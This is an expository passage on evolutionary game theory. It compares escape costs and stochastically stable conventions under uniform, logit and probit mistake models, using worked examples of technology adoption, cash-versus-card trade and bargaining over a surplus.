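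### Who deviates, and in what order

Suppose a population is in the basin of convention 1, a few people already use technology 2, and someone switches to technology 3 by mistake. Under logit choice, the cost of her mistake is the same whether she used technology 1 or technology 2 before, because it depends on her loss relative to the best response, not relative to her old technology.

Which user switches affects the next deviator. If a user of technology 1 switches instead of a user of technology 2, the population has one fewer user of technology 1 and one more user of technology 2. Technology 1's payoff lead over technology 3 is 11 against a user of technology 1 and −1 − 1 = −2 against a user of technology 2, so its average lead is 13/N lower. In a population of 100, the next user to switch to technology 3 by mistake therefore gives up 0.13 less in payoff.

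Suppose a user of technology 2 switches to technology 3, and then a user of technology 1 does the same. If the user of technology 1 switches first, the population reaches the same state at a cost 0.13 lower. The marginal bandwagon property guarantees that swapping the order in this way never raises the cost. If no user of technology 1 switches later on, one of them can switch in place of the user of technology 2 at the same cost, and the population still leaves the basin. By repeating these exchanges, Hwang and Rey-Bellet turn any escape path into one that costs no more and on which every deviator leaves the convention's own strategy. Under uniform mistakes the exchanges don't change the cost, so it is enough to consider such paths there too.

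What remains is the order of the mistakes. Starting from convention 1, a switch to technology 2 and then one to technology 3 cost

9 + (11 − 13/N)

and the same two switches in the opposite order cost

11 + (9 − 7/N)

Switching to technology 2 first and then to technology 3 has a lower cost than the reverse order, by 6/N. Technology 3 does well against users of technology 2, so a switch to technology 2 lowers the cost of the following switch to technology 3. A switch to technology 3 helps a later switch to technology 2 less, because technology 2 does badly against users of technology 3. For other values of d the difference is 6d/N, and it is the same at every state in the basin.

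Because the difference is constant, mistakes of the same kind can be grouped without raising the cost. Suppose that in a population of 100, ten people switch to technology 2, then five to technology 3, then ten more to technology 2. Moving the five to the end exchanges each of them with ten switches to technology 2, and these 50 exchanges lower the cost by 50 × 0.06 = 3. Moving them to the front raises it by 3. In another game, moving them to the front might lower the cost instead, or the order might not matter, but the two changes are always equal and opposite. One of the two moves therefore joins the two groups without raising the cost. The search for the lowest-cost escape can then be limited to paths on which all the switches to technology 2 come in one run and all the switches to technology 3 in another.

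### One mistake, repeated

Hwang and Rey-Bellet then show that in a large population one of the two runs must be empty. On an escape from convention 1 that ends where technology 2 has caught up with technology 1, technology 1's lead starts at 9. Each switch to technology 2 lowers the lead by 19/N and each switch to technology 3 lowers it by only 7/N, so nineteen switches to technology 3 lower it as much as seven switches to technology 2. Under uniform mistakes this rules out mixed paths immediately.

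Under logit choice the replacements might lose less payoff, so the argument also needs the fact that a mistake costs less when it is repeated. A path with runs of both kinds has two neighbouring paths that also just reach the edge, one with slightly more switches to technology 2 and one with slightly more switches to technology 3. Hwang and Rey-Bellet calculate that the average cost of these two neighbours is below the cost of the path between them. At least one neighbour therefore costs less, so a mixed path cannot have the lowest cost. In the example, the escape costs 2.13 per member of the population if everyone who errs goes to technology 2. If 10 per cent of the population go to technology 3, another 44 per cent still have to go to technology 2, and the cost rises to 2.57.

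The result is that the cheapest escape consists of a single mistake, made over and over. It holds for any number of strategies, provided that the game has the marginal bandwagon property and that for every set of strategies there is an equilibrium in which the population mixes exactly those. The escape cost is then the smallest of the two-strategy costs, one for each rival j:

uniform escape cost from i = smallest over j of aij / (aij + aji)

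logit escape cost from i = smallest over j of aij² / (2 × (aij + aji))

Sandholm and Staudigl had already found the same answer for three strategies under logit choice by solving a continuous optimisation problem. Their method ignores the requirement that population shares can't be negative, then checks that the solution meets it. With more than three strategies, the solution may violate it. Hwang and Rey-Bellet avoid this problem by starting from a finite population and altering one person's switch at a time, so every path they build is possible. They also prove a version for two populations, which they apply to bargaining.

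In small populations the least-cost escape can combine two kinds of mistake. *Payoff Dependent Dynamics and Coordination Games* (Hwang and Newton, 2016) studies coordination games in which people earn nothing unless their strategies match, and Hwang and Rey-Bellet report that it gives an example of such an escape under logit choice. Rounding can produce one, as in this invented case. Ten buyers trade with ten sellers. A buyer earns 1 in either convention. A seller earns 4.1 in convention 1 and 5.9 in convention 2, so sellers want to follow once more than 41 per cent of buyers have left convention 1. If only buyers err, five of them must do so, at a cost of 1 each. But after four buyers have left, a seller who deviates loses only 4.1 × 0.6 − 5.9 × 0.4 = 0.1. Five sellers can then deviate at a total cost of 0.5, which leaves the buyers indifferent, and the other buyers can follow at no cost.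 The whole escape costs 4.5 instead of 5.

With a thousand people on each side, 410 buyers bring the sellers exactly to the point of indifference, so there is no costly last step to avoid. This is why results of this kind refer to large populations. Hwang and Newton show that, in their class of games, repeating one mistake in one population gives a good approximation of the difficulty of leaving a convention.

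### Technology 2 under one rule, technology 1 under the other

Here are the costs of each single repeated mistake in the technology game, per member of the population:

| Mistake | Loss of the first deviator | Uniform cost | Logit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 9 | 9/19 = **0.474** | 81/38 = **2.13** |
| From 1 to 3 | 11 | 11/17 = 0.647 | 121/34 = 3.56 |
| From 2 to 1 | 10 | 10/19 = 0.526 | 100/38 = 2.63 |
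| From 2 to 3 | 8 | 8/16 = **0.500** | 64/32 = **2.00** |
| From 3 to 1 | 6 | 6/17 = **0.353** | 36/34 = **1.06** |
| From 3 to 2 | 8 | 8/16 = 0.500 | 64/32 = 2.00 |

The bold figures are the escape costs. Under uniform mistakes technology 2 is the hardest to leave, and under logit choice technology 1 is.

In this game, the hardest convention to leave is also the stochastically stable one. Under both rules, the lowest-cost exit from technology 1 leads to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. These exits form a loop, and removing the exit from one convention leaves a tree rooted at that convention. No tree with that root has a lower cost, because each exit in a tree costs at least the escape cost of the convention it leaves. The tree's cost is the sum of the three escape costs minus the root's own, so it is lowest when the root is the convention with the highest escape cost.

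| Root | Tree | Uniform cost | Logit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology 1 | 2→3→1 | 0.853 | 3.06 |
| Technology 2 | 3→1→2 | 0.827 | 3.19 |
| Technology 3 | 1→2→3 | 0.974 | 4.13 |

Half the population must err to leave technology 2, against 47 per cent for technology 1. But people who leave technology 1 lose 4.5 on average, compared with 4 for technology 2. Under logit choice, the difficulty of leaving is the share who must err multiplied by their average loss, so technology 1 is harder to leave even though its basin is slightly narrower.

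With only two strategies and linear payoffs, the rules always agree because both conventions' exit costs have the same denominator. With three strategies, the lowest-cost exit from each convention can lead to a different rival, so the denominators can differ. Under uniform mistakes, leaving technology 1 costs 9/19 and leaving technology 2 costs 8/16, so technology 2 is harder to leave. Under logit choice, the costs are proportional to 9²/19 and 8²/16, so technology 1 is harder to leave.

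Without technology 3, both rules would select technology 2, because a lone deviator loses 10 by moving from 2 to 1 and only 9 by moving from 1 to 2. Technology 3 is never selected itself, but it gives the population an easier way to leave technology 2 and then an easy way to reach technology 1. The move from 2 to 3 becomes easier as technology 3 improves and b3 rises. Both rules select technology 2 when b3 is below about 6.0, and both select technology 1 when it is between 7.9 and 9. Between these ranges, logit choice already selects technology 1 while uniform mistakes still select technology 2.

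### Leaving a convention and reaching a particular one

We can use an escape cost to estimate how long a population stays in a convention, but not how long it takes to reach a particular other convention. Sandholm and Staudigl treat these as separate problems for logit choice in three-strategy games that have the marginal bandwagon property and an equilibrium in which people use all three strategies. The distinction matters for trees because each arrow in a tree leads to a particular convention.

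The answer depends on a number that Sandholm and Staudigl call the skew of the game:

skew = (A12 − A13) + (A23 − A21) + (A31 − A32)

In the technology game the skew is −6 × d. Apart from its sign, this is the quantity that determined how much a path's cost changes when two neighbouring mistakes are swapped. If the skew is zero, the order of mistakes does not matter and the game is a potential game. The cost of a path then equals the fall in potential from its start to its end, as long as the people who switch are always leaving the best response. The lowest-cost path to another convention is the direct one, in which everyone who errs chooses the new strategy.

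Sandholm and Staudigl also use this to show that, in these three-strategy potential games, the long-run share of time spent in a state depends on its potential in the same way as with two strategies. Their result requires a potential only in the large-population limit of the game, whereas Blume's explicit formula requires one at every population size.

If the skew is not zero, it sets a direction around the three conventions. In one direction, the direct path from each convention to the next always has the lowest cost. In the other, a path that starts towards the third strategy may have a lower cost. On this path, the population first moves to the point where the old and third strategies have equal payoffs, and people then switch to the target strategy until all three payoffs are equal. From there, best responses can take the population to the target at no further cost.

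The technology game contains three such detours. The first person to switch directly from technology 1 to technology 3 loses 11. On the detour, people first switch to technology 2, until 53 per cent of the population use technology 1 and 47 per cent use technology 2. Both technologies then earn 4.79 and technology 3 earns −0.05, so switching to technology 3 loses only 4.84. This loss falls to zero once 40 per cent use technology 3, which adds ½ × 4.84 × 0.397 = 0.96 to the 2.13 from the switch to technology 2.

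| From | To | Direct path | Detour through the three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.56 | 2.13 + 0.96 = 3.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.63 | 2.00 + 0.55 = 2.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.06 + 0.73 = 1.79 |

The detours have a lower cost because people in a divided population earn little, so they lose less by trying something else. The detours do not change which technology prevails, because the minimum-cost trees use only the lowest-cost exits, which are direct.

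Under uniform mistakes, a divided population offers no such advantage. Sandholm and Staudigl point out that, by Kandori and Rob's results, the direct path always requires the fewest mistakes in these games. Moving directly from technology 1 to technology 3 requires mistakes by 65 per cent of the population, while the detour would require 87 per cent.

### A convention that holds out longer under logit choice

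To compare the two rules, Sandholm and Staudigl use a game with an adjustable payoff:

| Own choice | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 − q | 6 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The number q lies between 0 and 5 and is also the skew of the game. When q is zero, the game has a potential, which is 3 at convention 2 and 2.5 at the other two. Convention 2 therefore prevails under logit choice. Convention 1 has a higher payoff, 7, but it does not prevail because people who deviate from it still get 2.

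A lone player who switches from strategy 1 to strategy 2 in convention 1 loses 5 + q, while one who switches from 2 to 1 in convention 2 loses 6. Strategy 1 is therefore risk-dominant in a contest between the two once q exceeds 1. Under uniform mistakes, the population's long-run convention also changes from 2 to 1 at q = 1, but Sandholm and Staudigl find that under logit choice convention 2 prevails until q reaches 3.4.

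Setting q = 2 shows why:

| Mistake | Loss of the first deviator | Uniform cost | Logit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 7 | 0.538 | 1.88 |
| From 1 to 3 | 5 | 0.500 | 1.25 |
| From 2 to 1 | 6 | 0.462 | 1.38 |
| From 2 to 3 | 6 | 0.545 | 1.64 |
| From 3 to 1 | 5 | 0.500 | 1.25 |
| From 3 to 2 | 5 | 0.455 | 1.14 |

The lowest-cost tree to convention 1 runs 3→2→1 and costs 0.916 under uniform mistakes and 2.52 under logit choice. The lowest-cost tree to convention 2 runs 1→3→2 and costs 0.955 under uniform mistakes and 2.39 under logit choice. Both trees include the move from 3 to 2, so they differ only in the other move, which is 2 to 1 in the first tree and 1 to 3 in the second. The move from 1 to 3 takes half the population, against 46 per cent for the move from 2 to 1, so it costs more under uniform mistakes. It costs less under logit choice because the people who make it lose 2.5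 on average rather than 3.

Under logit choice, convention 2 therefore prevails even though strategy 1 beats strategy 2 in a direct contest, because the population can leave convention 1 by way of convention 3. As q grows further, moving from convention 2 to convention 1 takes fewer mistakes, and at q = 3.4 the logit cost of that move has fallen to 1.25, the same as the cost of moving from convention 1 to convention 3.

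In this game, uniform mistakes favour the convention with the highest payoff over a wider range of q than logit choice does. In the technology game, logit choice selects the technology with the highest payoff and uniform mistakes do not, so neither rule consistently favours the convention in which people are better off.

### When a mistake helps a different strategy

In the games so far, the two rules differ in how hard they make it to leave a convention, but people always leave by adopting the strategy that replaces it. Without the marginal bandwagon property, the easiest way to establish a strategy may be for people to adopt a different one.

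Young's standard example of the gap that he found in *The Evolution of Conventions* between stochastic stability and risk dominance has these payoffs:

| Own choice | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Convention 3 has the highest payoff, and strategy 3 pairwise risk-dominates each of the others. A lone deviator loses 8 by switching to strategy 1 in convention 3, and 6 by switching to strategy 3 in convention 1. She loses 3 by switching to strategy 2 in convention 3, and 2 by switching to strategy 3 in convention 2. The marginal bandwagon property fails only for strategy 2's advantage over strategy 3, which is 7 − 5 = 2 against someone who plays 2 but 5 − 0 = 5 against someone who plays 1.

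The population can leave convention 3 with fewer mistakes if players switch to strategy 1 instead of strategy 2. Strategy 3's lead over strategy 2 starts at 3. Each switch from 3 to 2 lowers that lead by 5/N, so 60 per cent of the population would have to make that mistake. Each switch from 3 to 1 lowers it by 8/N, so 37.5 per cent are enough. At that point strategies 2 and 3 both earn 5, and strategy 1 earns only 2.25. If strategy-3 players are the next to revise, they can move to strategy 2 without losing any payoff. The strategy-1 players then follow them, and the population reaches convention 2 without anyone having moved to strategy 2 by mistake.

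Of the other moves that matter, going from convention 1 to convention 2 takes mistakes by 12.5 per cent of the population, and going from 2 to 3 takes mistakes by 40 per cent. Convention 1 cannot win under uniform mistakes, because strategy 1 is a best response only when at least five sixths of the population play it.

| Move | Uniform cost | Logit cost |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
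| From 2 to 3 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| From 3 to 2 | 0.375 | 0.900 |
| Tree to convention 2 | 0.500 | 0.9625 |
| Tree to convention 3 | 0.525 | 0.4625 |

Uniform mistakes narrowly select convention 2. In a population of 40, the tree to convention 2 takes 5 + 15 = 20 mistakes and the tree to convention 3 takes 5 + 16 = 21.

Logit choice selects convention 3 by a wide margin, because the route out of it that needs fewer people, through strategy 1, involves large payoff losses. The first person to play strategy 1 in convention 3 earns 0 instead of 8, and the last one needed loses 2.75. The average loss is 5.375, so mistakes by 37.5 per cent of the population add up to a loss of 2.02 per member. Leaving through strategy 2 takes 60 per cent of the population, but the first person to switch loses only 3, and the losses total ½ × 3 × 0.6 = 0.9 per member.

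No mixture of the two mistakes costs less than 0.9, although Hwang and Rey-Bellet's theorem does not cover this game. A switch from 3 to 1 lowers strategy 3's lead over strategy 2 by 8/N, which is 1.6 times the 5/N from a switch to 2. But everywhere in the basin, a switch to 1 loses more than 1.6 times as much payoff as a switch to 2, so it always loses more payoff for the same reduction in the lead.

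Without strategy 1, both rules would select convention 3. Under uniform mistakes, adding this weak strategy changes the selection to convention 2, even though hardly anyone plays strategy 1 in the long run. That result depends on people making a mistake that loses 8 just as often as one that loses 3, and a rule that is only partly logit is enough to overturn it. Under the half-uniform, half-logit rule, a mistake costs its payoff loss or 1, whichever is smaller, and the least-cost escape from convention 3 combines two kinds of mistake. About 30 per cent of the population first switch to strategy 1, at a cost of 1 each, until strategy 3's lead over strategy 2 has fallen to 0.625. Switching to strategy 2 then costs less, and another 12.5 per cent do so. The escape costs 0.336, less than under either rule alone, but the move from convention 2 to convention 3 also costs less, at 0.3. The tree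 to convention 3 costs 0.363 and the tree to convention 2 costs 0.398, so the population settles on convention 3.

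## Two populations with different roles

In many coordination problems, the people who must match have different roles, such as buyers and sellers or tenants and landlords. Each side has its own payoffs and adjusts to what the other side does. Staudigl analysed the case where each side has two actions.

Take a town where each seller accepts either cash or cards and each buyer carries one or the other. They can trade only if the two match. Card fees reduce what a seller earns, while buyers find cards convenient. With invented payoffs:

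| | Both use cash | Both use cards | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller earns | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Buyer earns | 9 | 11 | 0 |

At each time step, one person drawn at random from the whole town can switch. She compares her average payoffs from cash and card, counting only buyers if she is a seller and only sellers if she is a buyer. All-cash and all-card are both conventions. A lone deviator from all-cash loses 6 if she is a seller and 9 if she is a buyer, while a lone deviator from all-card loses 4 if she is a seller and 11 if she is a buyer.

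Each side's payoffs now determine how many people on the other side must make mistakes. Buyers prefer cards once 45 per cent of sellers accept them, because 11 × 0.45 = 9 × 0.55. Sellers prefer cards once 60 per cent of buyers carry them, because 4 × 0.6 = 6 × 0.4. The town can therefore leave all-cash through mistakes by either 45 per cent of sellers or 60 per cent of buyers.

### A loss that stays the same

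In a single population each deviation makes the next one less costly, because the next reviser may meet the people who have already deviated. Sellers never trade with sellers. When 44 per cent of them have switched to cards by mistake, every buyer still carries cash, so the next seller to switch loses 6, exactly as the first one did. On a graph of the loss against the share of sellers who have erred, the line stays flat at 6 until it reaches the threshold. The area under it is a rectangle, where a single population gave a triangle:

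logit escape cost = threshold × full loss of a lone deviator

For sellers leaving all-cash this is 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 per seller. In a town with 100 sellers and 100 buyers, the four ways out are:

| Way out | Mistakes needed (uniform cost) | Loss per mistake | Total loss (logit cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all-cash, sellers err | **45** | 6 | **270** |
| From all-cash, buyers err | 60 | 9 | 540 |
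| From all-card, sellers err | 55 | 4 | **220** |
| From all-card, buyers err | **40** | 11 | 440 |

The bold figures are the escape costs. All-cash is harder to leave than all-card under both rules, but who breaks the all-card convention depends on the rule. Buyers break it under uniform mistakes, because only 40 of them have to err, while sellers break it under logit choice, because 55 sellers lose less in total than 40 buyers. A record of who moved first would therefore help to tell the rules apart, even in a game where both favour the same convention.

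The sellers whose mistakes move the town away from all-cash end up earning 4 instead of 6. Uniform mistakes and logit choice both allow this, but models of intentional mistakes rule it out. The difference matters most in bargaining, where the two sides want opposite things.

In the earlier two-strategy game with losses of 2 and 3, splitting the population into two roles also halves the uniform cost of leaving equilibrium 1 but leaves the logit cost about the same. When 200 people all meet one another, leaving takes 80 mistakes, and the losses add up to about 80. If the same people form two groups of 100 and each person meets only members of the other group, 40 mistakes in one group are enough. Each mistake incurs the full loss of 2, for a total of 80.

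### Why it does not help if both sides err

The table covers only cases where one side makes mistakes. But if a few buyers carry cards, a seller who accepts cards loses less, so leaving the equilibrium might be easier through some mixture of mistakes by both sides.

Staudigl treats the search for the best mixture as a steering problem. The state of the town is a point in a square, with the share of sellers using cards on one axis and the share of buyers using cards on the other. The path starts at the all-cash corner, and at every moment one chooses whether a seller or a buyer errs next. Each mistake adds the step cost at the current point, and the aim is to leave the basin at the lowest total cost. In a large town the path is close to a smooth curve, and Staudigl finds the best curve with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system at least cost.

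Let x1* and x2* be the shares of sellers and buyers using cards at the mixed equilibrium, here 0.45 and 0.6. Under uniform mistakes, every step adds the same amount to the escape cost anywhere in the basin, so the path with the lowest cost is the shortest one, which runs straight along an edge of the square. The escape cost from all-cash is therefore the smaller of x1* and x2*.

For logit choice, some bookkeeping shows why a mixture fails. Suppose a share y of the 100 sellers has already switched. A buyer who now switches by mistake loses

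9 − 20 × y = 20 × (0.45 − y)

Her switch lowers the loss of every later seller by 10/100 = 0.1. There are still 100 × (0.45 − y) sellers to go, so she saves them

10 × (0.45 − y)

in total. Her mistake costs twice as much as it saves, whatever y is, so the town leaves most easily if no buyer errs at all. The bookkeeping also covers paths on which the buyers reach their 60 per cent first, because the remaining sellers can then switch without loss.

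The factor of two is the ratio of the buyers' two losses added together, 9 + 11 = 20, to the sellers', 6 + 4 = 10. Staudigl calls this ratio α. If α were 1, a buyer's mistake would save exactly what it costs, and all paths that never turn back would be equally costly. If α were below 1, buyers would do all the erring. With payoffs scaled so that the sellers' losses add up to 1, the logit escape cost is

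smaller of 1 and α, times x1* × x2*

In the example, undoing the scaling gives 10 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 2.7, as before. For all-card, the shares become 0.55 and 0.4, so the cost is 10 × 0.55 × 0.4 = 2.2.

This makes it easy to see when the two rules agree. In the square, the two basins are rectangles in opposite corners that touch at the mixed equilibrium. (In the other two corners, where for instance most sellers accept cards but few buyers carry them, the outcome depends on who happens to revise first.) Uniform mistakes compare the shorter sides of the rectangles, and logit choice compares their areas. If the populations are equally large, both comparisons come down to the same number:

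- shorter sides: the smaller of x1* and x2*, minus (1 − the larger of the two) = x1* + x2* − 1
- areas: x1* × x2* − (1 − x1*) × (1 − x2*) = x1* + x2* − 1

All-cash is harder to leave under both rules if this quantity is positive, and here it is 0.05. It is positive exactly when all-cash is risk-dominant in Harsanyi and Selten's sense. For games with different roles, their criterion compares the products of the two sides' losses. These are 6 × 9 = 54 for all-cash and 4 × 11 = 44 for all-card, so all-cash is risk-dominant.

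Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that the rectangle formula also holds for any number of actions when the two populations are equally large. They use the conditions of their one-population theorem, except that the marginal bandwagon property now also allows an advantage to stay constant. The easiest escape is again a single repeated mistake, made by members of one population. Its cost is the smallest product of threshold and full loss over all rival conventions and both populations. Suppose the town can also adopt a phone app that earns a seller 3 and a buyer 15. Buyers want the app once 9/24 of the sellers accept it, so leaving all-cash through the app costs 0.375 × 6 = 2.25 per seller, less than the 2.7 through cards.

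The calculation for logit choice relies on losses that fall linearly. The losses curve if people care about risk as well as average payoffs, and a buyer's mistake may then add more to the total loss than it removes at one point and less at another. Under uniform mistakes only the thresholds matter, so the problem stays simple. For logit choice, Mohammadi and colleagues solved the case in which one convention offers both sides at least as good a payoff and at least as good a worst case, but left the general case open in 2026.

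### More buyers than sellers

If the town now has 200 buyers and still has 100 sellers, the payoffs and the threshold shares stay the same, but 60 per cent of the buyers is now 120 people and 40 per cent is 80.

| Way out | Mistakes needed (uniform cost) | Total loss (logit cost) |
|---|---|---|
| From all-cash, sellers err | **45** | **270** |
| From all-cash, buyers err | 120 | 1,080 |
| From all-card, sellers err | **55** | **220** |
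| From all-card, buyers err | 80 | 880 |

Under uniform mistakes, leaving all-card used to take 40 buyers and now takes 55 sellers. Leaving all-cash still takes 45 sellers, so the town settles on cards. Under logit choice, it still settles on cash. Staudigl measures the populations as masses of 1 and 2, which puts the mixed equilibrium at (0.45, 1.2). The uniform costs of leaving all-cash and all-card are 0.45 and 0.55, and the logit costs are 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54 and 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44.

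Population size drops out of the logit comparison because it multiplies the cost of leaving either convention by the same factor. Leaving all-cash costs the number of sellers × 6 × 9/20 if sellers err, and the number of buyers × 9 × 6/10 if buyers err. Both contain the product 54, and the corresponding costs of leaving all-card contain 44 instead. Adding buyers can change which side errs, but not which convention costs more to leave. Staudigl proves that logit choice selects the risk-dominant convention for any two population sizes, while uniform mistakes do so reliably only when the sizes are equal.

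Under uniform mistakes, the smaller side tips the population from one convention to the other because it has fewer members, and the number of them needed depends on the larger side's payoffs. In this town, all-card prevails when there are clearly more than nine buyers for every eight sellers, because buyers earn 11 with cards and 9 with cash. With fewer buyers, cash prevails, which the sellers prefer. In games like this one, where a mismatch earns nothing, a side that greatly outnumbers the other therefore gets the convention it prefers. This result depends entirely on the assumption that players are as likely to make a mistake that loses them 11 as one that loses them 4.

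### One buyer and one seller

If there is only one person in each role, a single mistake is enough to leave either convention, since the other person's best response is to follow. Under uniform mistakes both escape costs are 1, so the rule does not select between the conventions.

Logit choice still favors one convention. The person who loses less by switching is more likely to err, so the cost of leaving a convention is the smaller of the two losses. This cost is 6 for all-cash and 4 for all-card, so the pair mostly uses cash. Any rule that always assigns a higher step cost to a larger loss gives the same answer, because it ranks the same two numbers.

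With one person per role, though, play need not settle on the risk-dominant convention. If the seller earns 5 instead of 4 with cards, all-card becomes risk-dominant, since 5 × 11 = 55 is more than 54, and large populations of equal size settle on it under both rules. A single pair under logit choice still settles on cash, because the smaller of the two people's losses from deviating is 6 there and 5 in all-card. According to Staudigl, this cannot happen to a single pair if both people lose more by deviating from one convention than from the other, or if each person's two losses add up to the same total.

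### When large losses count for even more

Under probit choice, payoffs have normally distributed disturbances, and the step cost grows with the square of the loss. David Myatt and Chris Wallace developed it in *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (2002) as an account of behaviour in which nobody makes mistakes. In each period of their model, a newcomer with slightly unusual payoffs replaces a randomly chosen member of a single population and plays what is best for her. Occasionally a newcomer's payoffs are unusual enough that she goes against everyone else. Because the size of the loss matters, the model selects an equilibrium even in a population of two.

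With one population and equal noise, probit choice agrees with the other rules. With two populations it may not. Keep the sellers' payoffs at 6 with cash and 4 with cards, but let buyers earn 7 with cash and 13 with cards, and let the populations be equally large. All-card is now risk-dominant, by 52 to 42. The escape costs per member of one side, with d²/4 as the probit cost of losing d, are:

| Rule | Leaving all-cash | Leaving all-card | Prevails |
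|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes | 0.35 | 0.40 | Cards |
| Logit choice | 2.10 | 2.60 | Cards |
| Probit choice | 2.70 | 2.47 | Cash |

Under logit and probit choice, sellers' mistakes make up most of the cost of leaving either convention. Leaving all-cash takes fewer sellers, but until the buyers move, each seller who errs loses 6, compared with 4 when leaving the other convention. This makes a seller's mistake 1.5 times as costly under logit choice and 2.25 times as costly under probit choice, and the probit difference is enough to reverse the result. If the buyers' two payoffs add up to 20, uniform mistakes and logit choice favour cash when buyers earn more than 8 with it, and probit choice favours it when they earn more than about 6.6.

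The probit escape is also a mixture. Staudigl shows that when the step cost curves upwards, one side errs alone at first, and then both err together until they reach the mixed equilibrium. On the way out of all-cash, 20 per cent of the sellers switch first, at a cost of 6²/4 = 9 each. By then a buyer who switches loses only 3 instead of 7, which lowers the cost of the switch from 12.25 to 2.25. After that, four buyers switch for every seller, and the losses of both sides shrink to zero together. The two stages cost 1.8 and 0.9, for a total of 2.7, compared with 0.35 × 9 = 3.15 if only sellers had erred.

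How far probit choice departs from risk dominance depends on α. Staudigl proves that probit choice selects the risk-dominant convention when α = 1 and the populations are equal. In the example α is 2, because buyers have twice as much at stake. He finds that at α = 3 probit and logit choice select different conventions in a large set of games.

A second source of disagreement is where the noise enters. Staudigl adds equal noise to the average payoff of each action, but Myatt and Wallace add it to the payoffs in the table, so its size varies with the population state. The step cost is then half the squared loss divided by the variance of the noise at that state. In the single-population game with losses of 2 and 3, suppose the disturbances are independent and the payoff from coordinating on strategy 2 has three times the standard deviation, across people, of the payoff from coordinating on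 strategy 1. Leaving equilibrium 1 then costs 0.28 and leaving equilibrium 2 costs 0.15, so the population settles on equilibrium 1, which is payoff-dominant but not risk-dominant. Myatt and Wallace (1997) had already reported in *Adaptive Dynamics with Payoff Heterogeneity* that balanced variances lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium and that unbalanced ones may not.

With three or more actions, the chance of a probit mistake depends on every action that is better than the chosen one, not only on the best. Myatt and Wallace (2002) derived a formula for it in *A Multinomial Probit Model of Stochastic Evolution*, and Dokumacı and Sandholm (2011) corrected it in *Large Deviations and Multinomial Probit Choice*. Suppose an action earns 4 less than the best one. Someone is most likely to choose it because of a disturbance of +2 to its own payoff and −2 to the best one's, so the step cost is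 4²/4 = 4. If two other actions both earn 4 more, the disturbances must make the chosen action beat both, and the cost rises to 5.33. Under logit choice the cost is 4 in both cases. If one of those two actions earns only 1 more, the disturbance of +2 is already enough to beat it, so the probit cost stays at 4. The original formula gives 4.33 because it includes an upward disturbance to that action, which only makes the mistake less likely.

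## Dividing a surplus: which bargain becomes the norm

The cash-and-card town had only two possible conventions. When a landlord and a tenant divide a harvest, any division could become the convention, and a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied farming in Illinois, where landowners and farmers rely on customary contracts. These terms persist because people come to see them as fair and expect them from each other.

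*Conventional Contracts* (Young, 1998) models how one contract becomes customary when people respond to precedent and occasionally err. The division a population ends up with depends on what kind of errors people make.

### A surplus and two games

Suppose there are equal numbers of tenants and landlords, who meet at random in pairs. A contract gives the tenant a payoff of x and the landlord f(x), and both get 0 without a deal. The worked example in this section uses the invented frontier

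f(x) = 4 − x²

A tenant can get at most 2, which leaves the landlord nothing, and a landlord can get at most 4. Raising x a little lowers the landlord's payoff by 2x per unit, so the loss grows with x. Let s(x) = 2x be the slope of the frontier. The available contracts are a small step δ apart, so with δ = 0.1, for example, x = 1.1 and x = 1.2 are neighbours.

In the contract game, the two people must name the same contract. If they name different ones, both earn nothing.

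In the Nash demand game, each person names the payoff she wants. If the demands are compatible, each gets what she asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. A tenant who asks for 1.0 when her landlord is willing to leave her 1.2 earns 1.0 in the demand game and 0 in the contract game.

Bargaining theory offers several rules for how two people should divide a surplus. John Nash's 1950 solution is the contract that maximizes the product of the two payoffs. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Kalai's 1977 egalitarian solution gives both sides the same payoff.

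| Solution | Condition in the example | Tenant | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | x × (4 − x²) is largest | 1.155 | 2.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | x/2 = (4 − x²)/4 | 1.236 | 2.472 |
| Egalitarian | x = 4 − x² | 1.562 | 1.562 |

Theorists usually defend such solutions by their properties. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, starts from solutions that waste nothing, treat the two sides alike and do not depend on the units used to measure each side's payoffs. Among these, Nash's is the only one that stays the same when unchosen contracts are removed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only monotonic one, meaning roughly that a side never loses when the frontier moves outwards in its favour. Agents in the evolutionary models do not reason about such properties, yet in most cases one of these solutions is the hardest convention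 to leave.

### Mistakes that people would want to make

In the town, sellers' mistakes could move everyone from cash to cards, although sellers earn less with cards. Bowles and Naidu found this implausible as an account of how institutions change, and in 2005 proposed that deviations are intentional. *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2010) developed this idea. A person who deviates intentionally tries only contracts that would give her more than her current best response if everyone adopted them. Their example is someone who refuses to trade on terms that give most of the surplus to the other side, such as an employer who locks out workers whose demands he thinks excessive.

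In this model, "intentional" means only that the direction of a deviator's mistakes is restricted. She does not estimate her chances or coordinate with others, and she still loses payoff at the time. Both restricted and unrestricted mistakes can follow either the uniform rule or logit choice, so there are four combinations to compare.

Naidu and colleagues show the effect of the restriction in a contract game with three contracts:

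| Contract | Row player earns | Column player earns | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| C | 36 | 1 | 36 |

Under uniform mistakes in any direction, contract A is easy to leave. If 12 per cent of column players name C by mistake, row players prefer C, which gives them 36 rather than 5. Contract C is even easier to leave, since fewer than 2 per cent of row players need to name A. Leaving B takes mistakes by a quarter of the players on either side, so B becomes the norm. B is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and it gives each side a third of its best payoff.

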